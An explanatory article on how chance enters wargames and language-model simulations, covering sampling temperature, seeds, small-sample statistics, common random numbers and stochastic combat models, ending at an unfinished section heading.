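# Randomness in wargames and language-model simulations: dice, random events, sampling temperature and variation between runs

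## Where chance enters a simulation

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. The modern form comes from Prussia, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules in the 1820s for representing tactical manoeuvres as a game. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the armed forces of most nations adopted wargaming over the next two centuries, and businesses, emergency services and universities use it too. Researchers now also use large language models as players, and sometimes as the referee. These models are programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

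Many of these games include chance on purpose. The Ministry of Defence holds that chance must feature in a wargame because it is always present in war and because military personnel need practice in weighing risk. Games can introduce it through dice, look-up tables, computer-generated random numbers or event cards. A run is one complete play of a game, from the starting position to the end. Two runs with the same starting position and rules may end differently, one in a ceasefire and the other in war. Run-to-run variance is how much outcomes differ in this way. Language models add variation that nobody wrote into the rules, so anyone drawing conclusions from an outcome has to know what could have produced it.

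### One turn of a crisis game

In a small invented game, two states, Norland and Sudland, dispute a strait. A different language model plays each state, a third narrates, and a researcher's program runs the game.

The program opens the turn by shuffling six event cards, such as a storm, a sunk freighter and a leaked cable, and drawing one. An inject is an event that reaches the players from outside their own choices. In emergency and cyber exercises, injects are usually scripted. The Cyber Policy Portal's glossary defines them as pre-scripted events that controllers give to players, and the US Federal Highway Administration describes controllers working from a master list of scenario events. A scripted inject adds no chance, because the same freighter sinks on the same turn in every run. Drawing the inject from a shuffled deck makes it a chance mechanic, a rule that deliberately lets a random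 draw decide something. The designer controls this draw completely, including the number of copies of each card.

Some designers let a model choose the event instead. In *Crisis-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models manage a reputation through a crisis, a model picks the next event from a fixed pool of 15. The pool is fixed to keep the comparison fair, because a model that invented events freely could give one player a trivial crisis and another an impossible one. The pool limits what can happen but, unlike a deck of cards, does not show the odds of each event.

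Next, the two players move. Each model receives a description of the situation, including the card, and writes one of three moves: negotiate, blockade or strike. It writes through token sampling. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The researcher can control the sampling through a few settings, as far as the model's provider allows.

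A different token early in the text can lead to a different move, because the model generates all later text based on it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace this effect through a customer-service program, where a few changed tokens turn a request to look up an order into a request to escalate the case. That changes the input the program receives next. In the crisis game, the effect spreads from one state to the other as soon as the first state's move appears in the second's prompt.

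A move can also change for reasons other than the settings. The servers may compute slightly different probabilities for an identical request, for instance because they process it together with other people's requests. When outputs differ even though the input, the settings and the seed (explained below) are all the same, the variation is called nondeterminism. It is mostly controlled by the company that runs the servers, though researchers who run the model on their own machines can control more of it.

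Suppose Norland has chosen a blockade. The program rolls a die for each state's move, and a 4, 5 or 6 means success. Deciding the results of players' actions in this way is one form of adjudication. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes rigid adjudication, which follows predetermined rules, from free adjudication, which relies on an umpire's professional judgement, and it also lists mixed and consensual forms. Rigid adjudication need not involve chance. Mouat (2025), in *Tom Mouat Wargaming lecture*, divides it into deterministic and stochastic types. If the program always gave the blockade its average effect instead of rolling, it would be using expected-value adjudication.

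A game can also combine judgement and dice. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* describes matrix games, in which players argue for and against a proposed action, the referee sets its probability of success, and a die roll decides whether it succeeds. The roll is random, but the probability is the referee's judgement, and another referee might have set a different one.

At the end of the turn, the narrator model receives the result and writes a paragraph about it. The die has already settled the outcome, but token sampling still affects which details the narrator includes. One narration may mention two drowned sailors and another may leave them out, and the narration goes into the players' prompts on the next turn. If the researcher also lets the narrator decide whether the blockade succeeds, the model's judgement replaces the die, and nobody has written down the odds.

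When people play a wargame, their choices are a source of chance, just as token sampling is when language models play. The Ministry of Defence points out that players choose differently even when they face the same situation, and concludes that wargames are not reproducible. Human players have no temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose, and they remember the first attempt when they replay a turn.

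| Source of chance | Where it acts in the turn | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance mechanics | Event card, die | The designer, who sets the odds |
| Token sampling | Models' moves, narration | The researcher, as far as the provider allows |
| Unintended nondeterminism | Models' moves, narration | Mostly whoever runs the servers |
| People's choices | Moves and rulings, when people take part | Nobody directly; the organiser selects and briefs the participants |

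### Temperature and top-p

The setting that researchers report most often for token sampling is temperature. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a raw score z_i. The software divides every score by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible tokens, so the probabilities add up to one. For simplicity, suppose each of Norland's moves is a single token and the model gives negotiate a score of 2, blockade 1 and strike 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials become 54.598, 7.389 and 1, which add up to 62.987.

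| Move | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Blockade | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Strike | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The model's scores are identical in both columns, but Norland strikes in 9 runs out of 100 at the higher temperature and in fewer than 2 at the lower. The ratio between any two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so halving the temperature squares the ratio. Negotiation goes from about 7 times as likely as a strike to about 55 times. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the options. A temperature of 2 would flatten the distribution and raise the probability of a strike to 0.186, almost one run in five.

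Setting T = 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, a procedure called greedy decoding. Norland then always negotiates. Greedy decoding removes only the deliberate random draw. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned users of earlier versions that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

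Greedy decoding also does not necessarily produce the move that a model makes most often when it samples, so a result at temperature zero may not represent the model's behaviour at other settings. Moves run to many tokens, and a model can word the same decision in several ways. In a contrived example, the first token is "strike" with probability 0.4, and "hold", "wait" or "stand" with probability 0.2 each, where the last three all lead to the same decision to do nothing. Sampling at T = 1 yields restraint in about 60 runs out of 100. At T = 0 the software picks "strike", the likeliest single token, in every run.

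Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, then draws from that set. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it to keep the unreliable tail of improbable words out of generated text. In a crisis game, the improbable actions may be the ones the researcher wants to study. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, negotiation and blockade have a combined probability of 0.910, so the software discards the strike and Norland never attacks, however many times the researcher runs the game.

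No theory of crises specifies which temperature to use. People typically choose a value by ad hoc experiment for each application, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods. Some newer models restrict or ignore the setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model accepts temperature and top-p only when its preliminary reasoning is switched off; at any other reasoning level, a request that includes either setting returns an error. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed and ignored for Claude Opus 4.7 in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and for Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An ignored setting is more likely to mislead than an error, because an experimenter may report "temperature 0" in a methods section when the setting had no effect.

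### What a seed is

Computers usually make these draws with a pseudorandom generator rather than physical randomness. The generator is a fixed procedure that produces a random-looking sequence of numbers. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence.

The software turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a move by laying the moves' probabilities end to end across that range. At temperature T = 1, a number below 0.665 means negotiate, one from there to 0.910 means blockade, and anything higher means strike, so a draw of 0.95 gives a strike. At T = 0.5 the boundaries move to 0.867 and 0.984, and the same draw gives a blockade. Reusing a seed therefore guarantees the same decision only if the probabilities are also unchanged.

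Two runs with the same seed can still produce different dice rolls if their events draw on the random sequence in a different order. For example, a strike might require an extra roll for casualties. If Norland strikes in one run and negotiates in the other, the extra roll uses up a number, so every later roll in the first run comes from a different place in the sequence. Card shuffles, dice and token sampling may also use separate generators, and the researcher may be able to seed the game program but not the model provider's sampler.

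According to Hydari and Iqbal, repeating a model's text exactly requires the same model, input, sampling procedure and generator state, as well as arithmetic that gives equal results for equal inputs. When all of these match, the first token is the same, so the input to the second step is the same, and so on to the end of the text. A seed fixes only the generator state, and it has no effect on a person's choice or on a die rolled on a table. A run that a seed makes repeatable is still a single draw from the possibilities, and repeating it doesn't make its result any more typical.

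### Known odds and unknown odds

Before the program rolls for Norland's blockade, nobody knows whether it will succeed, but anyone who has read the rules knows that the probability is one half. Uncertainty about the outcome of a chance event whose probability is known is called aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty. The designer may have guessed that probability, though, and a real blockade of a real strait might succeed more or less often. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing the true probability, or how the system works, is called epistemic uncertainty. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) frames the distinction as the difference between asking what a random draw will turn out to be and asking which probability distribution is the relevant one.

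The review *Machine Learning* (2025) reports a common shorthand in which aleatory uncertainty is irreducible and epistemic uncertainty could be reduced with more information. But the same uncertainty may count as aleatory in one model and epistemic in another, a view that *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) supports. In the game, for example, the storm card is a one-in-six draw and there is nothing more to find out. A naval staff with a weather forecast would regard much of the same uncertainty as missing information.

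Repeating the game reduces only some of the uncertainty. A researcher can run it many times to better estimate how often a model strikes under given settings. But those runs can't be used to check whether even odds were right for the blockade, because they all used the odds the designer chose.

### When two runs end differently

Even in a game this small, chance readily produces different runs. Suppose each state picks its move with the T = 1 probabilities above, regardless of the card drawn, and the researcher changes nothing between two runs. The same card comes up in both runs one time in 6. A given state makes the same move in both runs with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51, so both states repeat their moves about 26 times in 100. The two dice give the same pair of successes and failures one time in 4. Multiplying these probabilities shows that two runs agree through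 the first turn about one time in 92.

Setting the temperature to zero would make the moves identical, ignoring nondeterminism, and raise the agreement between runs to one time in 24, the highest rate possible while the cards and dice stay random. If the researcher instead fixed the cards and dice and left the temperature at 1, the runs would agree about one time in 4. Under either arrangement, near-identical histories become rare after several turns, with each prompt containing the text of earlier turns.

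Now suppose the researcher changes Norland's instructions between runs. In the first run, Norland has no special instructions and the game ends in war. In the second, its prompt includes a policy of never striking first, and the game ends in a settlement. The policy may have kept the peace, but the cause may also have been chance. Sudland may have failed a roll that it passed in the first run, the random event may have been a storm instead of a sunk freighter, or the sampler may have picked a milder word in Norland's opening message. The same doubt arises if the researcher replaces one language model or team of officers with another and attributes the different result to the replacement.

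## What statistics allows us to conclude from a few runs

To find out whether a policy of never striking first keeps Norland out of war, the researcher must play each version of the game several times and count the wars. Suppose ten runs with the policy all end peacefully. The true war rate, meaning the share of runs that would end in war if the number of runs were unlimited, could still be well above zero. If that rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of ten peaceful runs is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Statisticians call 26% the one-sided 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce ten peaceful runs less than 5% of the time.

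The bound falls slowly. Thirty peaceful runs lower it to just under 10%, but it takes 59 to get below 5% and 299 to get below 1%. Some simulations concern even rarer outcomes, such as nuclear use, for which a short series without an incident is weak evidence of safety. One war in ten runs proves that war is possible under the rules and settings used, but is little evidence of how often it would happen.

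### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The percentage that a method really achieves is its coverage. The usual textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent observations follows a bell-shaped curve. For an observed proportion q in n runs, it gives

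q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this approach for tests of language models, with examples of 164 to several thousand questions. But if a simulation has only ten runs and the outcome never occurs, q is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly implies that ten runs established the rate exactly.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the formula does on small samples. They generated artificial test results with known success rates, in sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At every size, the textbook intervals contained it less often than they were supposed to. Even with 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed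 data, also did poorly.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximate method designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. The table applies three of these methods to ten runs.

| Outcome count | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
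|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 0 of 10 is 31% rather than 26% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. Ten runs can show whether an outcome is rare or usual, but little more, whichever method the researcher uses.

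### Three of ten against six of ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published counts of about this size. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, made by Anthropic, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

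The success rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test shows that chance could easily have produced the difference. If the two versions are equally capable, chance alone determines how the 9 successes in 20 attempts are split between them. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 9 successes over 20 attempts, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the earlier version gets three or fewer. A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37, meaning that equally capable versions would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such comparisons.

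A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the versions are equally capable. A method by Newcombe, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better choice for small samples, gives an interval for the difference from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better. The counts are compatible with a slight decline, no change or a very large improvement, but they make a large decline implausible.

A Bayesian calculation on the same counts looks more favourable to the later version. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the later version has the higher rate is about 90%. This is consistent with the p-value because the two numbers measure different things. Fisher's test calculates how likely results at least this extreme would be if both versions had the same success rate, while the Bayesian calculation gives no special weight to the possibility that the rates are the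 same. Someone who has to choose a version today could reasonably act on the 90%, but it would be a mistake to announce that the success rate had doubled, because the 90% doesn't measure how much better the later version is.

AISI had other grounds for calling the later version stronger, including its completion of a second simulated network that no model had completed before. The same post reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, equal counts are no better a guide to relative ability than unequal ones, because either model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

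### How many runs a comparison needs

Fisher's test had little chance of finding a difference here. With 3 successes for the earlier version, the later one would have needed 9 out of 10 to bring the p-value below the conventional 0.05. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each version would give a significant result about 12% of the time, calculated over all possible pairs of counts. This probability of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test.

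Researchers commonly aim for 80% power. For rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the standard approximation for the number of runs in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. For war rates of 10% and 30%, the average is 0.2 and the bracket comes to 1.109 + 0.461 = 1.570. Squaring that and dividing by 0.04 gives 61.6, so the researcher needs 62 runs with each policy to tell the two rates apart. Miller's general formula gives 59 because it uses a slightly different estimate of the variance under the assumption of no difference. Fisher's test is more conservative and requires roughly 70.

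The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Telling a 10% rate from a 50% rate takes about 20 runs per group, while telling 10% from 20% takes 199. Researchers therefore have to decide before they start how large a difference would matter. With ten runs per group, only a very large difference is likely to show up, and a published "no significant difference" may mean only that the study had too few runs to detect one.

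Numerical outcomes, such as an escalation score that rises with the hostility of a player's actions, carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes. Even so, for two groups with the same standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation requires about 16 runs per group. Detecting a difference half that size requires about 63.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write and run code. They ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each on the same task, improving a model that predicts late flights. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 range of the six combinations' averages. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28%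 to 44% of the time. Distinguishing the agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each.

Many runs can establish an average difference that is hard to see by comparing single runs. In the same study, a larger language model improved the score by 0.0091 on average, which was 7.1 standard errors from zero and so very unlikely to be due to chance. In a comparison of one run from each model, the smaller model would still have scored better 28% of the time.

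Averaging over many tasks makes each run more informative. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on 500 software repairs, ten times per configuration, and found that the overall score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary of the paper's power analysis, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. A single crisis scenario doesn't offer hundreds of tasks to average over, so it needs closer to what the flight experiment required.

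### Turns within a run

Moves in the same run depend on one another, so ten runs of 14 turns each give a researcher 140 recorded moves per player but fewer than 140 independent observations. Every prompt contains the earlier text, so a hostile message on turn 2 affects the next 12 turns, and a state at war on turn 8 is usually still at war on turn 9.

The intraclass correlation r measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variance that lies between runs rather than within them. With n runs of m turns, the effective number of independent observations is

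nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For r = 0.5, the effective number of observations is 140 / 7.5, or about 19. It would be 140 if the moves were independent, and 10 if every run were uniformly hostile or uniformly peaceful. Making the games longer barely helps, because at r = 0.5 ten runs give no more than 20 effective observations, however long the games last.

Suppose 30% of the 140 moves are hostile. The textbook formula gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way with 140 observations, but 21 points with the effective number of 19. The formula for the effective number assumes that any two turns in a run are equally correlated. Neighbouring turns probably resemble each other more than distant ones, so the result is approximate.

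*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checks this kind of correction on real test results, including school mathematics problems in which a single template generates many variants with different names and numbers. Each template corresponds to a run, and its variants correspond to turns. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems were drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when ten variants were drawn from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

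The plain formula underestimated the increase in spread by 13% to 21%. Qiu traced the error to his limited pool of templates, which made the 100-template samples more alike than samples from an unlimited supply would have been. A simulation can always generate another run, so the plain formula should fit it better in this respect.

Estimating r from the same ten runs is harder, because ten runs contain little information about how much runs differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, a standard way of allowing for dependence, and got 85% coverage with ten templates. Taking r from a separate pilot and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for grouped observations is inadequate in small samples, though a Bayesian model of the groups did well. The simplest precaution is to reduce each run to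 one number, such as its share of hostile moves, and treat ten runs as ten observations.

Repeated attempts at the same question are also not independent observations when the aim is to generalise to other questions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had models answer 50 research questions 64 times each, and their standard error formula divides by the total number of attempts, here 3,200. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, near the lowest they measured on that set, those attempts are worth only about 98 independent observations for this purpose. The formula contradicts the paper's own breakdown of the variance, which separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question.

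### Which source of chance matters

Knowing that outcomes vary doesn't tell the researcher whether to blame the dice or the language model. The law of total variance splits the two. If Y is the outcome and D the complete set of card draws and die rolls,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | D)] + Var(E[Y | D])

The first term on the right is the variance in outcomes when the dice are fixed and the model resamples its moves, averaged over many sets of dice. The second is the variance of the average outcome across sets of dice.

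To estimate how much variation comes from the dice and how much from the model, the researcher writes down several sequences of the game's draws and rolls in advance and plays several runs with each. Differences between runs that share a sequence come from the model. The researcher can also fix the model's random draws and change the dice, but only with control over the sampler's seed. Doing both produces a crossed design, a grid in which each row is a dice sequence, each column is a sampler seed, and each cell is a run. Differences between row averages measure the effect of the dice, and differences between column averages measure the effect of token sampling. The remaining variation is the interaction between the two, where a move matters only if a roll falls a certain way. If the servers are nondeterministic, the researcher has to play each cell more than once to separate that variation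 from the interaction.

A one-turn example shows why both halves are necessary. Suppose war breaks out only if Norland chooses to strike and then passes a roll with even odds. If Norland strikes with probability 0.090, as in the temperature example, the overall probability of war is 4.5%.

| Held fixed | Drawn afresh | Share of the variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The die | The model's move | 95% |
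| The model's move | The die | 52% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a war requires both a strike and a successful roll. In the full grid, the die alone accounts for 5% of the variance, the model alone for 48%, and their interaction for 48% (figures are rounded). A rule that made every strike succeed would double the war rate, though a researcher who had only fixed the die might conclude that it hardly matters. This is because a source's share of the variance measures how much it scatters the results around their average, not how much it affects the average itself.

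In longer games, runs in the same column of the grid gradually become less alike, even though they share a sampler seed. Once a different roll has changed the prompt, the same seed acts on different probabilities and produces text that has little in common with the text in the next row. Most of the model's contribution to the variation between runs then appears as interaction between the dice and the sampler seed.

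Published measurements suggest that the share of variance due to differences between runs differs greatly between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues found intraclass correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. At the low end, 70% of the variance came from the same model answering the same question differently. A figure from one scenario may therefore not carry over to another.

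The same method can isolate the variation a referee introduces. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, a language model judged the same recorded attempts three times. The two agents' success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Repeating the whole process, with fresh attempts each time, gave 1.21 and 0.70. The paper concludes that both kinds of noise are small, but three repetitions cannot support that very firmly, because measuring variation takes even more runs than measuring an average. With normally distributed scores, an observed standard deviation of 1.21 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 7.6.

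Repeating each dice sequence wastes runs if the researcher only wants the average outcome. Mustahsan and colleagues analyse the equivalent choice between more tasks and more attempts per task. With 400 attempts in total, and five times as much variance between tasks as within them, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same reasoning, a simulation should use new dice for every run unless the researcher wants to separate the sources of variation or compare two conditions.

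### Giving both conditions the same luck

For a comparison, such as Norland with and without its policy, the variance that counts is that of the difference. If A and B are the outcomes of one run under each condition,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero when the runs are independent and positive when circumstances that lead to a bad outcome under one condition tend to do so under the other. The researcher can make it positive by using common random numbers, which means giving both runs the same draws, so that the same storm arrives on turn 2 and the same roll decides the blockade. Part of the luck then cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. If the two outcomes have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be with independent runs, so a fifth as many pairs of runs give the same precision.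 A negative correlation would increase the variance, for instance if a storm helped Norland under one policy and hurt it under the other.

Card players use the same idea. In duplicate bridge, every table plays the same deals, and the organisers score each partnership against others that held the same cards, so a strong hand isn't mistaken for skill. In two-player poker, the players can play a deal, then swap seats and replay it, each holding the cards the other had.

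Averaging out luck in card games takes a lot of play. The poker program Libratus played four professionals for 20 days before its developers could show that it was better, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Another approach corrects the score for luck afterwards, using estimates of how much each position is worth. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced such a correction for games with hidden information. It cut the standard deviation to a third, which gives the same statistical significance with about a tenth of the data. The correction does not bias the result, even when the estimates are imperfect.

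Shared draws also change the analysis. Fisher's test assumes independent groups, so it ignores the pairing. For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two conditions ended differently. If the policy makes no difference, each such pair is equally likely to favour either condition. Six of these pairs, all in the same direction, give a two-sided p-value of 0.03, while five give 0.06. A comparison with fewer than six pairs therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however well the runs are matched.

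Two runs with the same seed often don't have the same luck, because one extra draw shifts all later ones, as the strike with its extra casualty roll showed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still makes a random draw for each vaccinated person to see whether the vaccine works, so later events get different numbers and the epidemic takes a different course. The paper proposes computing each draw from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "Norland's blockade, turn 3", instead of taking the next number in a sequence. Adding the useless vaccine is also a good check, because if it changes the outcome, the draws are misaligned.

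Correct alignment also has limits, because the two histories eventually stop containing the same events. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, using a model of HIV transmission to compare continuing a circumcision programme with ending it. Compared with merely reusing the seed, aligning the draws reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after 5 years, 2.3 after 20 and 1.4 after 50. By year 50 the programme had affected most of the simulated population in some way, so the two histories had little random variation in common that could cancel out.

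Language models probably reach this point much sooner. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and that these small differences grow into different strategies. Changing Norland's instructions changes its prompt from the start. If one run is at war by turn 6 and the other is negotiating, a blockade roll in the first has no counterpart in the second. Shared dice are still worth using because they take almost no effort, but they should help most with outcomes in the first few turns.

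### Errors that repetition does not remove

All these methods reduce the scatter of the results around their own average. They do nothing about an average that is wrong, an error that statisticians call bias. The expected squared error of an estimate from n independent runs is

bias² + variance / n

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose real blockades succeed 30% of the time, but the designer gave them even odds. After ten rolls, a typical interval reaches about 31 percentage points either side of 50% and includes the true value. After 1,000 rolls it reaches only 3 points and excludes it. More runs have made the researcher more confident of the wrong answer.

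Some ways of reducing variance introduce bias. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more stable. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions, from one third to 1. At temperature 1 it scores 67% on average. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, and the average rises to 75%. This removes the variation in its answers, but the score no longer measures how the model behaves at temperature 1.

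Selecting runs is another source of bias. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the best rule-abiding result out of three, the typical score rose by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to the larger language model. Keeping the best result is sensible for a team that needs one good program. But anyone who reports the best or most dramatic of several runs as typical can show an effect as large as that of a model upgrade when there is no real effect.

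The choice of scenarios can have a similar effect. Qiu also examined 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects of very different sizes. When he picked projects with equal probability and then drew tasks from each, his estimate of the average score for the full set was 3 to 4 points too low, because small projects counted too much. Drawing more samples this way would have reproduced the error.

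The test environment may also differ from the world it represents. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A thousand attempts would measure the success rate on that network precisely, but would leave the success rate against a defended network as uncertain as it was after ten. The researchers in the flight experiment could check for such a difference because they had data from a later year. The programs kept only a third of their improvement on the new flights, and more runs on the original year's data would not have revealed this loss.

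## Computer combat models: random draws compared with fixed averages

Suppose four warships must cross a strait under enemy fire. Each survives with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the mission succeeds if at least three get across. Expected-value adjudication always applies the average result, which here is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 ships, so the mission fails in every run. If the program instead draws a random number for each ship, all four survive with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.240, and exactly three survive with probability 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3, or 0.412. The mission then succeeds in 65% of runs.

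Both methods give an average of 2.8 surviving ships per crossing. They give different results for success because a real crossing always ends with a whole number of ships. The error from using fixed averages matters most when planners compare options, such as decoys that raise each ship's chance of survival.

| Survival probability per ship | Average survivors | Result with fixed averages | Success rate with random draws |
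|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | Always fails | 31% |
| 0.70 | 2.8 | Always fails | 65% |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | Always succeeds | 74% |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | Always succeeds | 99% |

With fixed averages, decoys that raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 still result in certain failure, but a further increase of 0.05 makes success certain. With random draws, the first improvement adds 34 percentage points to the success rate and the second adds 9, so a planner who relied on the averages would buy the wrong decoys.

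If X is the random quantity and f converts it into an outcome, the average outcome E[f(X)] generally differs from f(E[X]), the outcome of the average. The two are sure to match only when f is a straight line. When f curves upwards, E[f(X)] is at least as large as f(E[X]). This is Jensen's inequality, which *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* calls the "Flaw of Averages". Suppose an air defence battery can stop four missiles a minute and four arrive on average. With fixed averages, nothing gets through. But if two arrive in half the minutes and six in the other half, two get through in each busy minute, an average of one per minute. A threshold doesn't curve in a single direction, so fixed averages can err either way, underrating the mission at 0.70 and overrating it at 0.75.

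In *The Stochastic Versus Deterministic Argument for Combat Simulations*, Lucas (2000) argued from this mathematics and the nature of combat that most combat models should be stochastic, that is, include random draws. A deterministic model has none, so the same inputs always give the same result. According to Lucas, replacing a random element with a fixed value almost always biases the outcome. He gave examples from attrition (the loss of troops and equipment), detection, timelines, tracking, queues and data fusion (combining reports from several sensors).

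### A missile battle with and without chance

Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, measured how far apart the two kinds of model can be. He started from an existing deterministic model in which two fleets fire missiles at each other simultaneously. For fleet B, facing fleet A,

ships lost by B = (missiles fired by A − missiles intercepted by B) / hits needed to disable a ship

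The loss can't fall below zero or exceed the size of the fleet. In his first example, each side has six ships. Each ship fires four accurate missiles and intercepts two incoming ones, and two hits destroy it. The model therefore predicts that each fleet loses (24 − 12) / 2 = 6 ships, which is all of them.

Armstrong then replaced the fixed numbers with random ones that had the same averages. Each ship now had eight missiles and four interceptors, each with a 50% chance of working, and the damage per hit also varied. Mutual destruction, the only possible result in the deterministic model, now had a probability of 29%. Each side had a 25% chance of destroying the other and keeping some ships, and in the remaining 21% of cases both had survivors. The average number of survivors per fleet changed much less, from zero to 0.88 ships.

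In a second set of calculations, with different missile numbers and success rates taken from naval studies, Armstrong varied the size of fleet B. When both sides had six ships, the deterministic model again predicted mutual destruction, while the random model gave B a 19% chance of victory. With a seventh ship, B's chance of victory was 100% in the deterministic model and 67% in the random one. Applying the deterministic equation to his inputs leaves B with an average of only 0.88 of a ship afloat, which the model counts as a certain victory.

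The models agreed when either side had a large advantage, so fixed averages are misleading mainly in close fights. A model without variation also can't represent a fleet's preference for predictable or unpredictable conditions. Armstrong showed that the stronger fleet should prefer predictable conditions, while a fleet that would lose on average should prefer unpredictable ones, because its best hope is a lucky result.

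Armstrong calculated the probabilities directly, using formulas simple enough for a spreadsheet, so he didn't need to run thousands of simulated battles. The formulas assume that the number of survivors roughly follows a bell-shaped curve, which Armstrong acknowledged may not suit every case.

### Reinforcements that make a side do worse

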